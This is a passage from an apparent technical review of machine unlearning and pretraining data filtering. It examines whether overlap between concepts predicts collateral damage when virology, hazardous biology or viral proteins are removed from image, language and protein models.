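Wang and colleagues studied the same link in image generators and tried to prove that overlap makes some damage unavoidable. Their overlap coefficient, κ, is the exact form of the "entanglement coefficient" described earlier. They take each concept's region of activation space at one layer and one step of image generation, expand it by a distance ρ and define

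κ = vol(target region ∩ all other regions) / vol(target region),

where vol is volume.

Suppose that after unlearning, no prompt produces the target concept with a probability above ε. Let γ be a limit on how far unlearning moves the activations of prompts for other concepts, on average. The theorem states that

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

L limits how quickly the probability of producing a concept can change as the activations move. After erasure, a prompt that always produced a horse must do so with probability at most ε, so its activations must move by at least (1 − ε)/L. According to this argument, if other concepts occupy a share κ of the horse region, their activations must move too, so perfect erasure without disturbing other concepts is impossible whenever κ is above zero.

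The result depends on two stated assumptions. The first is that the probability of producing each concept changes smoothly with the activations, so that a finite L exists. The second is that successful erasure moves every activation in the target region by at least some minimum distance, including activations from prompts for other concepts. Wang and colleagues' measurements supported both assumptions. They tested the second on six unlearning methods that erased "horse".

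The argument depends heavily on the second assumption. A single layer doesn't determine the finished image, because the generator also passes information around that layer. An edit might therefore use other information to treat a horse prompt and a donkey prompt differently, even when their activations at that layer are close together. The researchers partly allow for this by making L describe the whole network, but overlap at one layer still can't rule out a more precise edit elsewhere.

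The proof also needs a regularity assumption to get from a share of the target's region to a share of the other concepts' prompts, because the two shares can be very different. If a generator could draw 100 other concepts and only six overlapped with "horse", at most 6% of prompts spread evenly over the 100 could fall in the horse region, even with a κ of 0.8. The bound is more plausible for a target's close neighbours than for everything a model can draw.

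The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator, and measured neighbour preservation, which is how well the generator still draws related concepts after editing. The original model scores 100. After unlearning with STEREO, a method designed to resist indirect prompts, the score was 31.96 for "castle" (estimated κ 0.27) and 1.81 for "dog" (estimated κ 0.89). Scores for cats, horses and bears fell in between, and were lower where overlap was higher. The average distance that STEREO moved neighbouring concepts' activations rose almost in proportion to κ, from 75.9 for "castle" to 257.0 for "dog".

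Wang and colleagues tested 13 unlearning methods on five concepts. Averaged over the concepts, no method both erased the target in more than 90% of direct requests and kept neighbour preservation above 80. TRUST came closest, with 94.2% erasure and a preservation score of 76.4. For methods that intervene during generation without changing the model's weights, κ was only weakly related to damage. Wang and colleagues attribute this to these methods' smaller effect on activations, which also left some of them unable to reliably block the target when prompts were indirect, such as "a jockey at the racetrack".

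Four of the five original concepts had a κ between 0.77 and 0.89, so "castle" alone accounted for the wide range of overlap. Five more concepts, with κ from 0.37 ("snake") to 0.83 ("car"), filled the gap. Averaged over four unlearning methods, neighbour preservation fell steadily as overlap rose, but only from 65.0 to 58.8. The direction fits the theorem, but the effect is much smaller than the comparison of dogs with castles suggests.

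That comparison also mixes neighbours that belong to the removed category with neighbours that don't. The neighbours of "dog" include puppies and labradors, and those of "horse" include foals and mares, whereas those of "castle" are buildings such as palaces, which need not be castles. A labrador is a dog, so a generator that can no longer draw dogs should also fail to draw labradors. Some of what the researchers count as collateral damage for animals is therefore successful removal. Neighbours that belong to the removed category probably also increase κ. Medical articles that contain biology raise the same problem for language models.

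Overlap also varied between generators. The estimate for "castle" was 0.27 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but 0.72 in SDXL, a later model. Even in the older model, it was 0.77 when the researchers measured it at an earlier step of image generation, although the ranking of concepts was fairly stable across steps. A forecast from training data might rank concepts by overlap, but it would have trouble predicting absolute values.

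### Which neurons capabilities share

If networks packed unrelated concepts into the same neurons whenever they ran short of space, removing virology could damage almost any other capability, and co-occurrence would poorly predict which ones. Recent work suggests that such packing is less common than researchers had thought. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers had misread the best-known evidence for it, including a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

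Part of its evidence concerns InceptionV1, an early image classifier in which almost none of the last layer's neurons seemed interpretable. Cammarata reports that with later improvements to the architecture, and the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If so, much of the apparent mixing came from the architecture and from weak tools for studying neurons. Statistics about the training data could not have predicted that part of the mixing, because the data did not change.

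*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) summarizes the claim that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main function, when positive and negative activations are counted separately. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how many neurons one model needs at a time. Loss rose by just 2.9% when the researchers kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons on each token, in the parts of each layer that the model selects for that token.

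inneratom-ai tested 23 models using the same limit on loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token (the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family), but the number they needed rose about twentyfold. Sparse activity leaves more room for capabilities to use different neurons. But if each prediction depends on more neurons in a larger model, a developer may have to find and remove more of them.

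In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

A neuron that rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once can still be used for unrelated subjects in different texts. In one of their examples, a neuron adds the name "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting that neuron would remove a contribution to both facts, although the model might still recall them through other neurons. For predicting collateral damage, a neuron's uses across the whole corpus matter more than whether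 two of them occur on the same token.

If these findings hold up, neurons are shared mostly among related concepts. Widespread damage to distant subjects is then less likely, but damage between virology and general biology remains a concern because they are closely related. The findings also don't explain why related concepts share neurons. Such concepts tend to occur together, as the proposal requires, but they also resemble each other and call for similar reasoning.

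### Removing capabilities as directions

The worked example showed that editing a direction can spare a capability that deleting a neuron would harm. *SCALPEL* (Fu, Duan and Cai, 2026) applies a similar idea to Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. It adds a trainable change of rank 2 to each weight matrix, which means that the change responds to only two directions in the layer's input and alters only two in its output.

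The researchers train these changes until the model assigns about the same probability to correct and incorrect answers on the target task, while penalizing any effect on the layers' outputs for general text. The target tasks are translation, common sense, moral reasoning, analogies and a grammar task that requires identifying who receives something in a sentence.

Accuracy on the target tasks fell by 0.20 to 0.43, while the average score on 24 tasks, originally 0.50, stayed between 0.47 and 0.50. Fu and colleagues compared this with eight ways of finding the ten components most important to a task and adding noise to them. On the grammar task, those methods reduced accuracy by at most 0.38 and lowered the average score to between 0.03 and 0.25.

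The comparison favours editing directions, but it doesn't fairly test directions against units. Fu and colleagues trained their edits to protect other text, whereas the alternatives only added noise. Adding noise to a well-chosen component can do a lot of harm that a trained edit to the same component would avoid.

The results also don't establish that each capability occupies only two dimensions. Fu and colleagues found that edits of rank 4 and rank 8 often removed less of a capability than edits of rank 2, and took this as support for the idea that capabilities are low-dimensional. But an edit of rank 4 can reproduce any edit of rank 2, so if it removes less, the training probably found a worse solution. For common sense, accuracy fell by 0.21 with rank 2 and by only 0.03 with ranks 1, 4 and 8, which looks more like unstable training than a property of the capability.

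The average over 24 tasks could also hide serious damage to one closely related task. Fu and colleagues found that related tasks had similar edits, with language tasks forming clusters separate from reasoning tasks. If similar edits indicate overlap, removing one language task should harm other language tasks more than reasoning tasks. Testing all pairs of the 24 tasks would show whether overlap between directions predicts damage, which the proposal requires.

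A method may also cause little collateral damage because it hides a capability without removing it. A model that assigns equal probability to right and wrong answers may still contain the knowledge needed to tell them apart. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge.

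This may explain part of why RMU did unusually little damage to retained capabilities in the experiments by Wybitul and colleagues. When Shilov and colleagues used RMU to unlearn biology and then retrained the model on some biology text, the model recovered its original performance in 50 steps. The model trained with selective gradient masking took 350 steps, as many as the model trained with the stricter filter. Hiding knowledge may require little change to representations that other subjects use. A test of whether overlap predicts damage should therefore compare methods that remove the capability equally thoroughly. An equal rise in loss doesn't guarantee that they do.

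### When one skill needs another

Two capabilities can also be entangled because one uses the other as a step. Explaining how a virus copies itself may require knowing what ribosomes do, no matter how often the training text mentions the two together. This functional dependence differs from overlap, because a network could store the two kinds of knowledge in entirely separate units and still fail at virology if it lost the units for general biology.

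Michaud and colleagues found a related dependence in learning. On an artificial task with skills that build on each other, some networks had to train on a broad range of examples to learn a narrow skill. Learning the simpler skills first made the harder ones much faster to learn. But a trained network might no longer need the simpler skills. Data filtering could therefore harm a capability that would survive if a developer deleted the same prerequisite after training.

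Functional dependence can't easily explain the main result of Wybitul and colleagues. Their six models learned from the same articles, so the ways other subjects inherently require biology were virtually the same in all six, yet the damage from weighted gradient ascent differed fourfold. Dependence may instead set the minimum damage that remains after training has separated the representations as far as possible.

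The direction of the damage could help to distinguish dependence from the sharing that a missing corner produces. In the worked example, removing virology harmed general biology, but removing general biology did not harm virology. If virology depends on general biology, the damage should run the other way. Researchers could remove each subject from copies of the same model and compare the damage. They would need to divide the damage by the added loss on the forget set, as Su and colleagues do, because general biology is a much larger subject and removing it would probably disturb more of the network.

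## Virology and general biology in language models

Text that requires detailed virology probably almost always requires general biology too, but most biology text involves no virology. If so, the proposal implies that removing virology from a model will mainly damage its knowledge of closely related biology, such as how cells copy genetic material or how the immune system recognizes an infection. Its knowledge of ecology and plant anatomy should suffer little, and its knowledge of subjects outside biology even less.

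Virology and immunology share vocabulary and methods, so similarity between texts predicts the same pattern. Finding the pattern would therefore support the proposal only weakly, but failing to find it would count against the proposal.

### How much text involves virology

The description of the training data is itself an assumption. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide one relevant count in *Deep Ignorance*, for which they trained models with and without text related to hazardous biology. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on such subjects, kept 6,178 of the terms, and flagged every document that contained at least two. This filter, mentioned earlier, caught 98% of its target but also flagged a lot of harmless text. It flagged 8.42% of about 410 million web documents, and 9.36% of the documents in a final training stage that included more scientific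 papers.

These figures don't measure how much text requires virology, because the list includes terms from all over biology, such as "bioinformatics", "memory B cells" and "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells). The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in a labelled collection were in hazardous papers, so most of its uses could still be harmless. The error rates they report imply that more than half of the harmless documents in one test set, most of them on general biology, contained two or more of the terms. Counting words can't separate virology from general biology well enough to fill in the table from the worked example.

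O'Brien and colleagues found that the filter often mistakenly flagged non-technical documents about the economic and social effects of COVID-19. These documents are about a virus but require almost no molecular biology. Like the smallpox history in the worked example, they belong in the virology-only corner only if virology includes non-technical facts about viruses.

### Removing hazardous biology after training

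*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test of whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge. It has 4,157 multiple-choice questions, 1,520 on biology and the rest on cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that is related to dangerous capabilities but safe to publish, so a model's score is only a proxy for its hazardous knowledge.

The researchers removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge together from two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. They used an early form of RMU, the method described in the previous section. This form pushes the model's activations on hazardous text in the direction that separates a prompt calling the model a novice from one calling it an expert, whereas the later form pushes them in random directions.

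The table shows accuracy in percent, and random guessing would score 25. The ordinary exams come from MMLU, a benchmark of 57 school, university and professional subjects.

| Exam | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
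| Hazardous cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| All MMLU subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

Scores fell most in the subjects closest to the knowledge being removed. Zephyr-7B lost all of its above-chance score on the virology exam, but only about 2% of it in college biology. Yi-34B lost about 91% in virology and 10% in college biology. Both models also lost more in computer security than in college computer science. Li and colleagues count the loss of introductory virology as a failure of precision, because they wanted to remove only expert knowledge.

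Yi-34B's performance in college biology fell more than Zephyr-7B's, but the researchers tuned the weight on preserving other text separately for each model, setting it to 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for Yi-34B. The larger drop therefore doesn't show that virology is more entangled with biology in larger models.

The retain set was general Wikipedia text, so little in the procedure specifically protected biology. The researchers had collected general biology papers for the retain set, but the method worked better with text unlike the forget set. Preserving the model's behaviour on these papers apparently conflicted with removing hazardous biology. One would expect this conflict if general and hazardous biology share representations, but also if the two sets of papers simply contained some of the same facts.

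Hazardous chemistry was not a target, yet accuracy on those questions fell from 44.2% to 40.5% in Zephyr-7B and from 54.4% to 50.2% in Yi-34B. As a share of the above-chance score, both models lost more on hazardous chemistry than on college biology, which doesn't fit a simple ordering by subject. Some of this may be noise, since there were only 412 chemistry questions. If the difference is real, the method may have affected knowledge connected with weapons as well as knowledge connected with biology, and a co-occurrence table for virology and biology would not capture the connection with weapons.

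#### Less precise methods

Li and colleagues also tried three existing unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B. This table shows how many percentage points each lost.

| Method | Hazardous biology | Virology | College biology | All MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early RMU | 36.2 | 29.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| LLMU | 6.0 | 12.1 | 11.1 | 13.3 |
| SCRUB | 22.1 | 11.4 | 11.8 | 6.6 |
| SSD | 10.3 | 12.0 | 16.7 | 17.0 |

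The other three methods damaged college biology about as much as virology, or more. LLMU and SSD also did more damage to the average MMLU subject than to the hazardous biology they were supposed to remove. Damage to the same model, trained on the same data, can therefore be concentrated near the target or spread across every subject, depending on the method.

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) is the closest of the four methods to deleting units. It shrinks parameters that are more important for the forget set than for the retain set. With Wikipedia text as the retain set, a parameter used throughout biology could meet that criterion even though it isn't specific to the target. That might explain the loss in college biology, but it can't explain a drop of 17 points across all subjects. The result is a poor test of whether virology and biology share units, because SSD damaged so much else.

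#### Physics, law and economics

Li and colleagues also used an early version of RMU to remove physics, law and economics from Zephyr-7B, and each time tested the model on a neighbouring subject.

| Removed subject | Its accuracy | Neighbouring subject | Its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 22.2 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 33.5 |
| Law | 56.7 → 22.9 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 32.4 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 29.0 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 36.8 |

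Removing law eliminated about 84% of the model's above-chance score in jurisprudence. Removing economics eliminated about 43% in econometrics, and removing physics about 11% in mathematics. The highest and lowest figures have simpler explanations than degree of entanglement. Jurisprudence is arguably part of law, so some of the loss there was intended. The mathematics score started less than ten points above chance, so it had little room to fall. The researchers had also taken most equations and exercises out of the physics textbooks in the forget set, so the text contained little mathematics to unlearn.

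This last detail affects how to interpret any forecast based on co-occurrence. Physics and mathematics constantly appear together in ordinary physics textbooks, but much less in the edited ones. To test whether co-occurrence during training causes the damage, a researcher would have to repeat the removal with and without the equations.

#### Fewer harmful answers

In *SoSBENCH*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of removal with 3,000 requests for harmful scientific help, divided equally among biology, chemistry, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. They used another language model to judge whether each answer violated a safety policy.

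After RMU, Mixtral-8x7B's overall share of violating answers fell from 80.6% to 77.5%. Its rate for biology fell from 79.2% to 57.2%, while the rates for the other five subjects changed by three points or less. Zephyr-7B showed a similar but smaller effect, and its biology rate fell from 93.0% to 87.0%. In both models, all of the improvement came from biology, since the average rate for the other subjects rose slightly.

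Jiang and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to worse performance in biology. That is plausible, but the violation rate would fall whether a model no longer knew the answer or refused to give it. They also report that average MMLU accuracy fell by about one point in each model, but a loss confined to biology would barely change this average. Medicine is close to biology, yet its violation rate fell by only one point in Mixtral-8x7B and by less in Zephyr-7B. If the unlearning weakened the biology that medicine depends on, it didn't weaken it enough to make many harmful medical answers unusable.

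### Leaving hazardous biology out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every flagged document. A milder version used a trained classifier to review the flagged documents in the final stage of training, which reduced the share removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. The researchers replaced the removed documents with flagged ones the classifier had approved, to keep the amount of science about the same.

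Hazardous biology was tested in two ways because models can often guess the answers to multiple-choice questions. One test used only questions that other models could not reliably answer from the answer choices alone. The other had the model rate the probability of each answer separately, so that it couldn't compare them. All figures are percentages.

| Training data | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | All MMLU subjects | Average of four general tests |
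|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Stricter filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Milder filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

Filtering brought performance close to chance on the second test and did little harm to general performance. The stricter filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the milder one barely lowered it, perhaps because the milder filter kept more ordinary science. Differences this small could also come from random variation between training runs.

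The researchers tested ordinary biology with high school and college exams. They left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap with the hazardous questions. They describe the effect on general capabilities, including these two biology exams, as minor. They claim no apparent net degradation only for subjects outside biology.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report a similar experiment at Anthropic. A classifier scored every document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers removed documents above a chosen score and added others to keep the number of training examples the same. Accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost a third of its above-chance accuracy. Accuracy on chemistry and biology exam questions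 did not drop significantly.

The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance on the hazardous questions, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the headline figure of 33% suggests. With so little advanced knowledge, the model may also have had little advanced biology for filtering to remove.

Chen and colleagues also tried removing more documents. Filtering too aggressively mainly reduced performance in chemistry and biology, rather than in code, prose or general knowledge. The proposal predicts this ordering, but explaining it doesn't require shared units. A classifier for dangerous chemistry and biology will wrongly flag ordinary chemistry and biology more often than novels or computer programs. The model is then trained on less material from those subjects, so it performs worse in them.

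### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering individual tokens can reduce this side effect. Rathi and Radford's models were too small to show dangerous capabilities, so they removed medicine instead, while trying to keep biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, which they filtered by dropping whole documents or by acting on individual medical tokens.

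They tried two forms of token filtering. In the first, the model reads the medical tokens as context but never trains on predicting them. In the second, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it. The first form keeps sentences readable, but lets the model learn something about medical words from how they help predict the words around them.

The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the largest model matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, with filtered models falling further behind unfiltered ones in medicine.

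A filter can remove more medicine just by being more aggressive, so the 7,000-fold and 30-fold slowdowns aren't enough to determine which method is better for biology. Rathi and Radford therefore varied how much each method filtered, from 3% to 50% of all tokens, in models with 521 million parameters. At the same loss on medical articles, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology articles.

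The reason is probably that biology and medicine often appear in the same documents but in different tokens. Only about half the tokens in the documents that the researchers' classifier labelled as medical were medical, so dropping those documents also removes a lot of text about other subjects, including biology. The comparison is therefore a fairly direct example of co-occurrence in documents causing collateral damage. But the damage here comes from losing useful training text, so the result supports counting co-occurrence at the level of tokens but not the proposed link through shared units.

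Token filtering did not protect biology completely. On multiple-choice exams, the largest models did slightly worse in biology, but no worse in other sciences or in subjects outside science. They scored near chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams. Again, the subject closest to the filtered material lost the most, although some of the loss may have occurred because the classifier mistook biology tokens for medicine.

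### A removable virology module

The removable virology module mentioned earlier comes from GRAM, or gradient-routed auxiliary modules, a method by Roland and colleagues. Each layer of a transformer contains a large block of neurons that processes every token. GRAM keeps this block as a shared core and adds a small module of neurons for each restricted subject. The restricted subjects in the main experiment were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

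Training depends on the label of each batch of text:

1. On general text, the core usually runs alone. One time in five, a randomly chosen module also runs, so that the core learns to work with or without it.
2. On virology text, the core and the virology module run together. The module always learns from the batch, but the core learns from it only half the time.
3. After training, the developer can switch the virology module off.

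The second step is a compromise between never training the core on virology papers and always doing so. Training on them teaches the core whatever general biology they contain, but it also teaches the core more virology, so switching off the module removes less.

The first step addresses a problem described earlier, in which the remaining neurons had adapted to neurons that the researchers later removed. GRAM's core learns general text mostly without the modules, so it has little opportunity to depend on them.

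The main model had 800 million parameters and trained on 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, scientific papers and code, plus about 40 million tokens for each restricted subject. Roland and colleagues found that GRAM matched separately filtered models at keeping and removing the restricted subjects, and performed nearly as well as an ordinary model on general text. They also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models without the restricted subjects fell further behind ordinary models on those subjects, but stayed close on everything else.

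A simpler experiment with children's stories shows how much a model can learn about a subject from other text. The researchers removed all the stories about a deadline or time limit from the training data. A model trained on the rest predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model did after 65% of its training. With GRAM, the figure was 61%. The other stories evidently contained most of what the model needed to predict these. Virology is more specialized, but a model that never trained on virology papers will still have some of the knowledge that helps predict them.

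The score for general text combines web pages, papers and code. The biology closest to virology is only a small part of this, so even a large drop in immunology performance would hardly change the score. Testing whether closer subjects are harmed more would require scoring general text by subject after switching off each module. If the proposal is right, removing virology should harm immunology more than astronomy, and removing nuclear physics should harm other physics more than immunology. The comparison would use the same model, so differences between models could not explain the results.

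Even so, damage in GRAM would be a poor predictor of damage in ordinary models, because GRAM's training procedure is designed to separate the subjects. Like selective gradient masking, GRAM shows that developers can influence how much two subjects overlap in a model.

### Learning without virology and storing it separately

The filtering experiments show that a model can learn ordinary biology well without text on hazardous biology. They don't show how entangled virology and general biology are in a model that learned both, because the filtered models never had to store virology.

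In the worked example, suppose the developer filters out the 20 documents that require virology. The network then trains on 80 documents that require general biology and 900 that require neither subject. It needs one neuron, which represents only general biology. Filtering can therefore succeed no matter how heavily a network trained on all 1,000 documents would mix the two subjects, even if deleting that network's virology neuron would harm its performance on general biology.

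Shilov and colleagues' filtering of Wikipedia suggested that leaving text out of training can weaken a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects that the text would have helped to teach. Filtering out virology could therefore weaken knowledge of cell biology even if a model trained without filtering would store the two subjects in completely separate units.

Filtering and removal therefore measure different kinds of dependence. The damage from filtering depends on how much the missing text would have helped the model learn other subjects. The damage from removal depends on what the trained model uses for both subjects and on how precise the removal method is. Only results from removal are relevant to the proposal's second link, from shared units to damage.

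O'Brien and colleagues come closest to comparing the two directly. They also applied circuit breaking, a removal method, to the model trained on unfiltered data. Circuit breaking trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text become perpendicular to the original ones, while preserving its activations on harmless text. Filtering and circuit breaking had similarly minor effects on general capabilities. Circuit breaking suppressed hazardous knowledge slightly better on the multiple-choice test, and filtering did slightly better when the model rated each answer separately.

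The model with circuit breaking regained its knowledge of hazardous biology much more easily with further training, so the method had probably hidden much of that knowledge instead of removing it. As with RMU, that may explain why circuit breaking did so little damage. The limited damage therefore may not mean that ordinary training had stored hazardous biology separately enough for a precise method to remove it.

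The models from this study are public, so other researchers could make a fairer comparison. They could start with the unfiltered model, remove its knowledge of hazardous biology as thoroughly as possible, and compare what it still knows about biology with what the filtered model knows. If the edited model were much worse at immunology than the filtered one, missing text could not explain the difference, because the edited model had trained on more of the relevant text. The cause would have to be shared storage or an imprecise removal method. Repeating the test with several removal methods would help distinguish these two causes.

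### What biology exams can miss

Most of the evidence that models keep their general biology knowledge after virology is removed comes from high school and college exams. An exam on photosynthesis, inheritance and the parts of a cell resembles the biology-only documents in the worked example, where removing virology did no harm. A model could therefore score well on such an exam and still be seriously damaged in areas closer to virology.

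The exams are also short. The college biology exam has 144 questions, so Zephyr-7B's drop from 65.3% to 64.6% is a difference of one question. Yi-34B got nine more questions wrong than before. If only a few of the 144 questions involve infection or immunity, a model could fail all of them and still appear to have kept its knowledge of biology.

Multiple-choice questions can also hide losses. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model could score 46% on the hazardous biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. For about a third of the questions they checked, three language models all chose correctly from the answer choices alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed such questions from their multiple-choice test, but studies that use ordinary exams usually don't. If the college biology exam has similar shortcuts, a model could forget a lot of biology before its score changed much.

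Researchers also disagree about whether introductory virology is knowledge to remove or to keep. Li and colleagues treated a lower score on the MMLU virology exam as unwanted damage. O'Brien and colleagues left the exam out of their measure of ordinary biology, and Rathi and Radford counted it as part of the medicine they wanted to remove. The same drop in score could therefore make one method look imprecise and another look successful.

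Some of the knowledge that WMDP targets is also useful. Of its 1,520 biology questions, 345 concern viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this research has significant benefits for gene therapy, but include it because they judge that wide access to the knowledge could be harmful. A model that loses its ability to help with gene therapy therefore gets a better safety score, and a college biology exam probably won't detect the loss.

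A better test would use several sets of questions at increasing distances from the target, such as introductory virology, immunology, cell biology, plant biology and geology, with enough questions in each to detect a drop in accuracy of a few points. Researchers could also measure the model's loss on articles from each subject, as Rathi and Radford did for biology as a whole, since loss can reveal changes too small to alter the choice of answer. The proposal would then have to predict more than the order of the subjects. Immunology and cell biology both resemble virology, but they probably occur with it at different rates, and different combinations are probably missing from the training data. If those differences predicted the damage after accounting for similarity, the result would be much harder to explain without the training data.

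## Viral and non-viral proteins in biological sequence models

Documents often cover both virology and general biology, but viral and non-viral proteins never appear in the same training example for a protein language model. A protein is a chain of amino acids, written as a string of letters, with one letter for each of the 20 standard amino acids. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings. In the most common design, it learns to predict hidden letters from the rest of the string. To do this well, it has to learn which amino acids tend to go together, and these patterns reflect how proteins fold and what they do.

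Each training example is a single protein, so viral and non-viral proteins never appear in the same example. If capabilities learned from separate examples stay separable, a model should be able to lose its ability with viral proteins with little effect on its ability with other proteins.

Some viral proteins have relatives outside viruses, so the two groups are partly connected. For example, retroviruses such as HIV use an enzyme called reverse transcriptase to copy their genes into DNA. Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* that retrotransposons, mobile pieces of DNA in the genomes of animals, plants and fungi, also encode this enzyme. A model could therefore learn about the viral version from the cellular one without seeing both in the same example.

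### Training without viral proteins

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained 23 models from scratch, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the architecture of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein language models. The full dataset contained about 50 million proteins, one from each group of similar proteins in the UniRef50 database. Some models trained on the full dataset, and the rest trained on what remained after one of four nested filters.

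| What the filter removed | Proteins removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| All viral proteins and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect animals, plants, fungi and other eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

Every model trained on about 315 billion tokens, whichever filter the researchers used. They left out the two narrowest filters at the largest size.

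They measured the models' loss on 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral proteins held out of training. They also correlated the models' predictions of mutation effects with laboratory measurements from 31 experiments on viral proteins and 186 on non-viral ones. Accurate predictions are valuable because such experiments can take weeks or months (*ViroGym*, 2026). Finally, they tested whether a simple classifier could use a model's attention to find amino acids that are far apart in the chain but touch in the folded protein.

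Filtering out all viral proteins changed the loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008 nats (the unit of loss) at any model size, which changes the typical probability of the correct amino acid by less than 1%. Performance on viral proteins fell, and fell more in larger models. In this table, positive numbers in the two loss columns mean the model got worse.

| Model size | Added viral loss from removing all viral proteins (nats) | Further viral loss from also removing close relatives (nats) | Change in viral mutation correlation from removing all viral proteins |
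|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | −0.124 |

An increase of 0.173 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct amino acid by about 16%. The change in mutation prediction was statistically significant only for the two largest models. In the largest model, precision at finding long-range contacts fell by 2.8 percentage points in viral proteins and rose by 0.6 points in non-viral proteins. A gain this small could be chance, because the researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

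As models grow, unfiltered ones improve faster on viral proteins than filtered ones, so the gap between them widens. From the smallest to the largest model, the mutation correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with all viral proteins filtered out. The gain with filtering was thus about 36% of the gain without it (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, it was about 99%.

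Transfer therefore seems to be one-sided. Training on non-viral proteins helps a model with viral ones, but training on viral proteins has almost no measurable effect on how well it handles the rest. Group size may explain much of this asymmetry, because the filter for all viruses removes less than 1% of the data. Removing an equally small and varied set of bacterial proteins might have just as little effect on everything else. Testing this would show whether the asymmetry is specific to viral proteins.

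### Why retroviruses lose the most

The Retroviridae family accounts for about 77.5% of the added loss on viral proteins in the 3-billion-parameter model trained without them, according to Maiwald and colleagues, who included only families with at least 20 test proteins. The next family, Picornaviridae, which includes poliovirus, accounts for less than 7%.

The reported figures imply that loss rose by roughly 0.75 nats on retroviral proteins and 0.05 on other viral proteins, so the average for all viral proteins depends heavily on how many retroviral proteins are in the test set. Retroviral proteins make up about 18% of the viral test set but only about 3% of the viral proteins in the training data, because the researchers drew the test proteins separately from several categories of virus. A test set with the same proportions as the training data would probably show a much smaller average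 increase.

Mutation prediction follows a similar pattern. In the largest model, the correlation fell by an average of 0.342 in the six experiments on retroviral proteins. Those six experiments account for just over half of the total drop across all 31 viral experiments. The correlation fell by only 0.018 in nine experiments on the family that includes influenza. It fell by 0.294 for the family that includes dengue, but with only three experiments, the confidence interval includes zero.

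The largest unfiltered model performed best on retroviral proteins, with a loss of 1.05 nats compared with 1.64 on the next best family, so filtering had the most room to worsen performance there. Across families, filtering tended to do more harm where the unfiltered model performed better. Forecasting the damage therefore requires an estimate of how well the model would have learned the capability without filtering, which co-occurrence counts do not provide.

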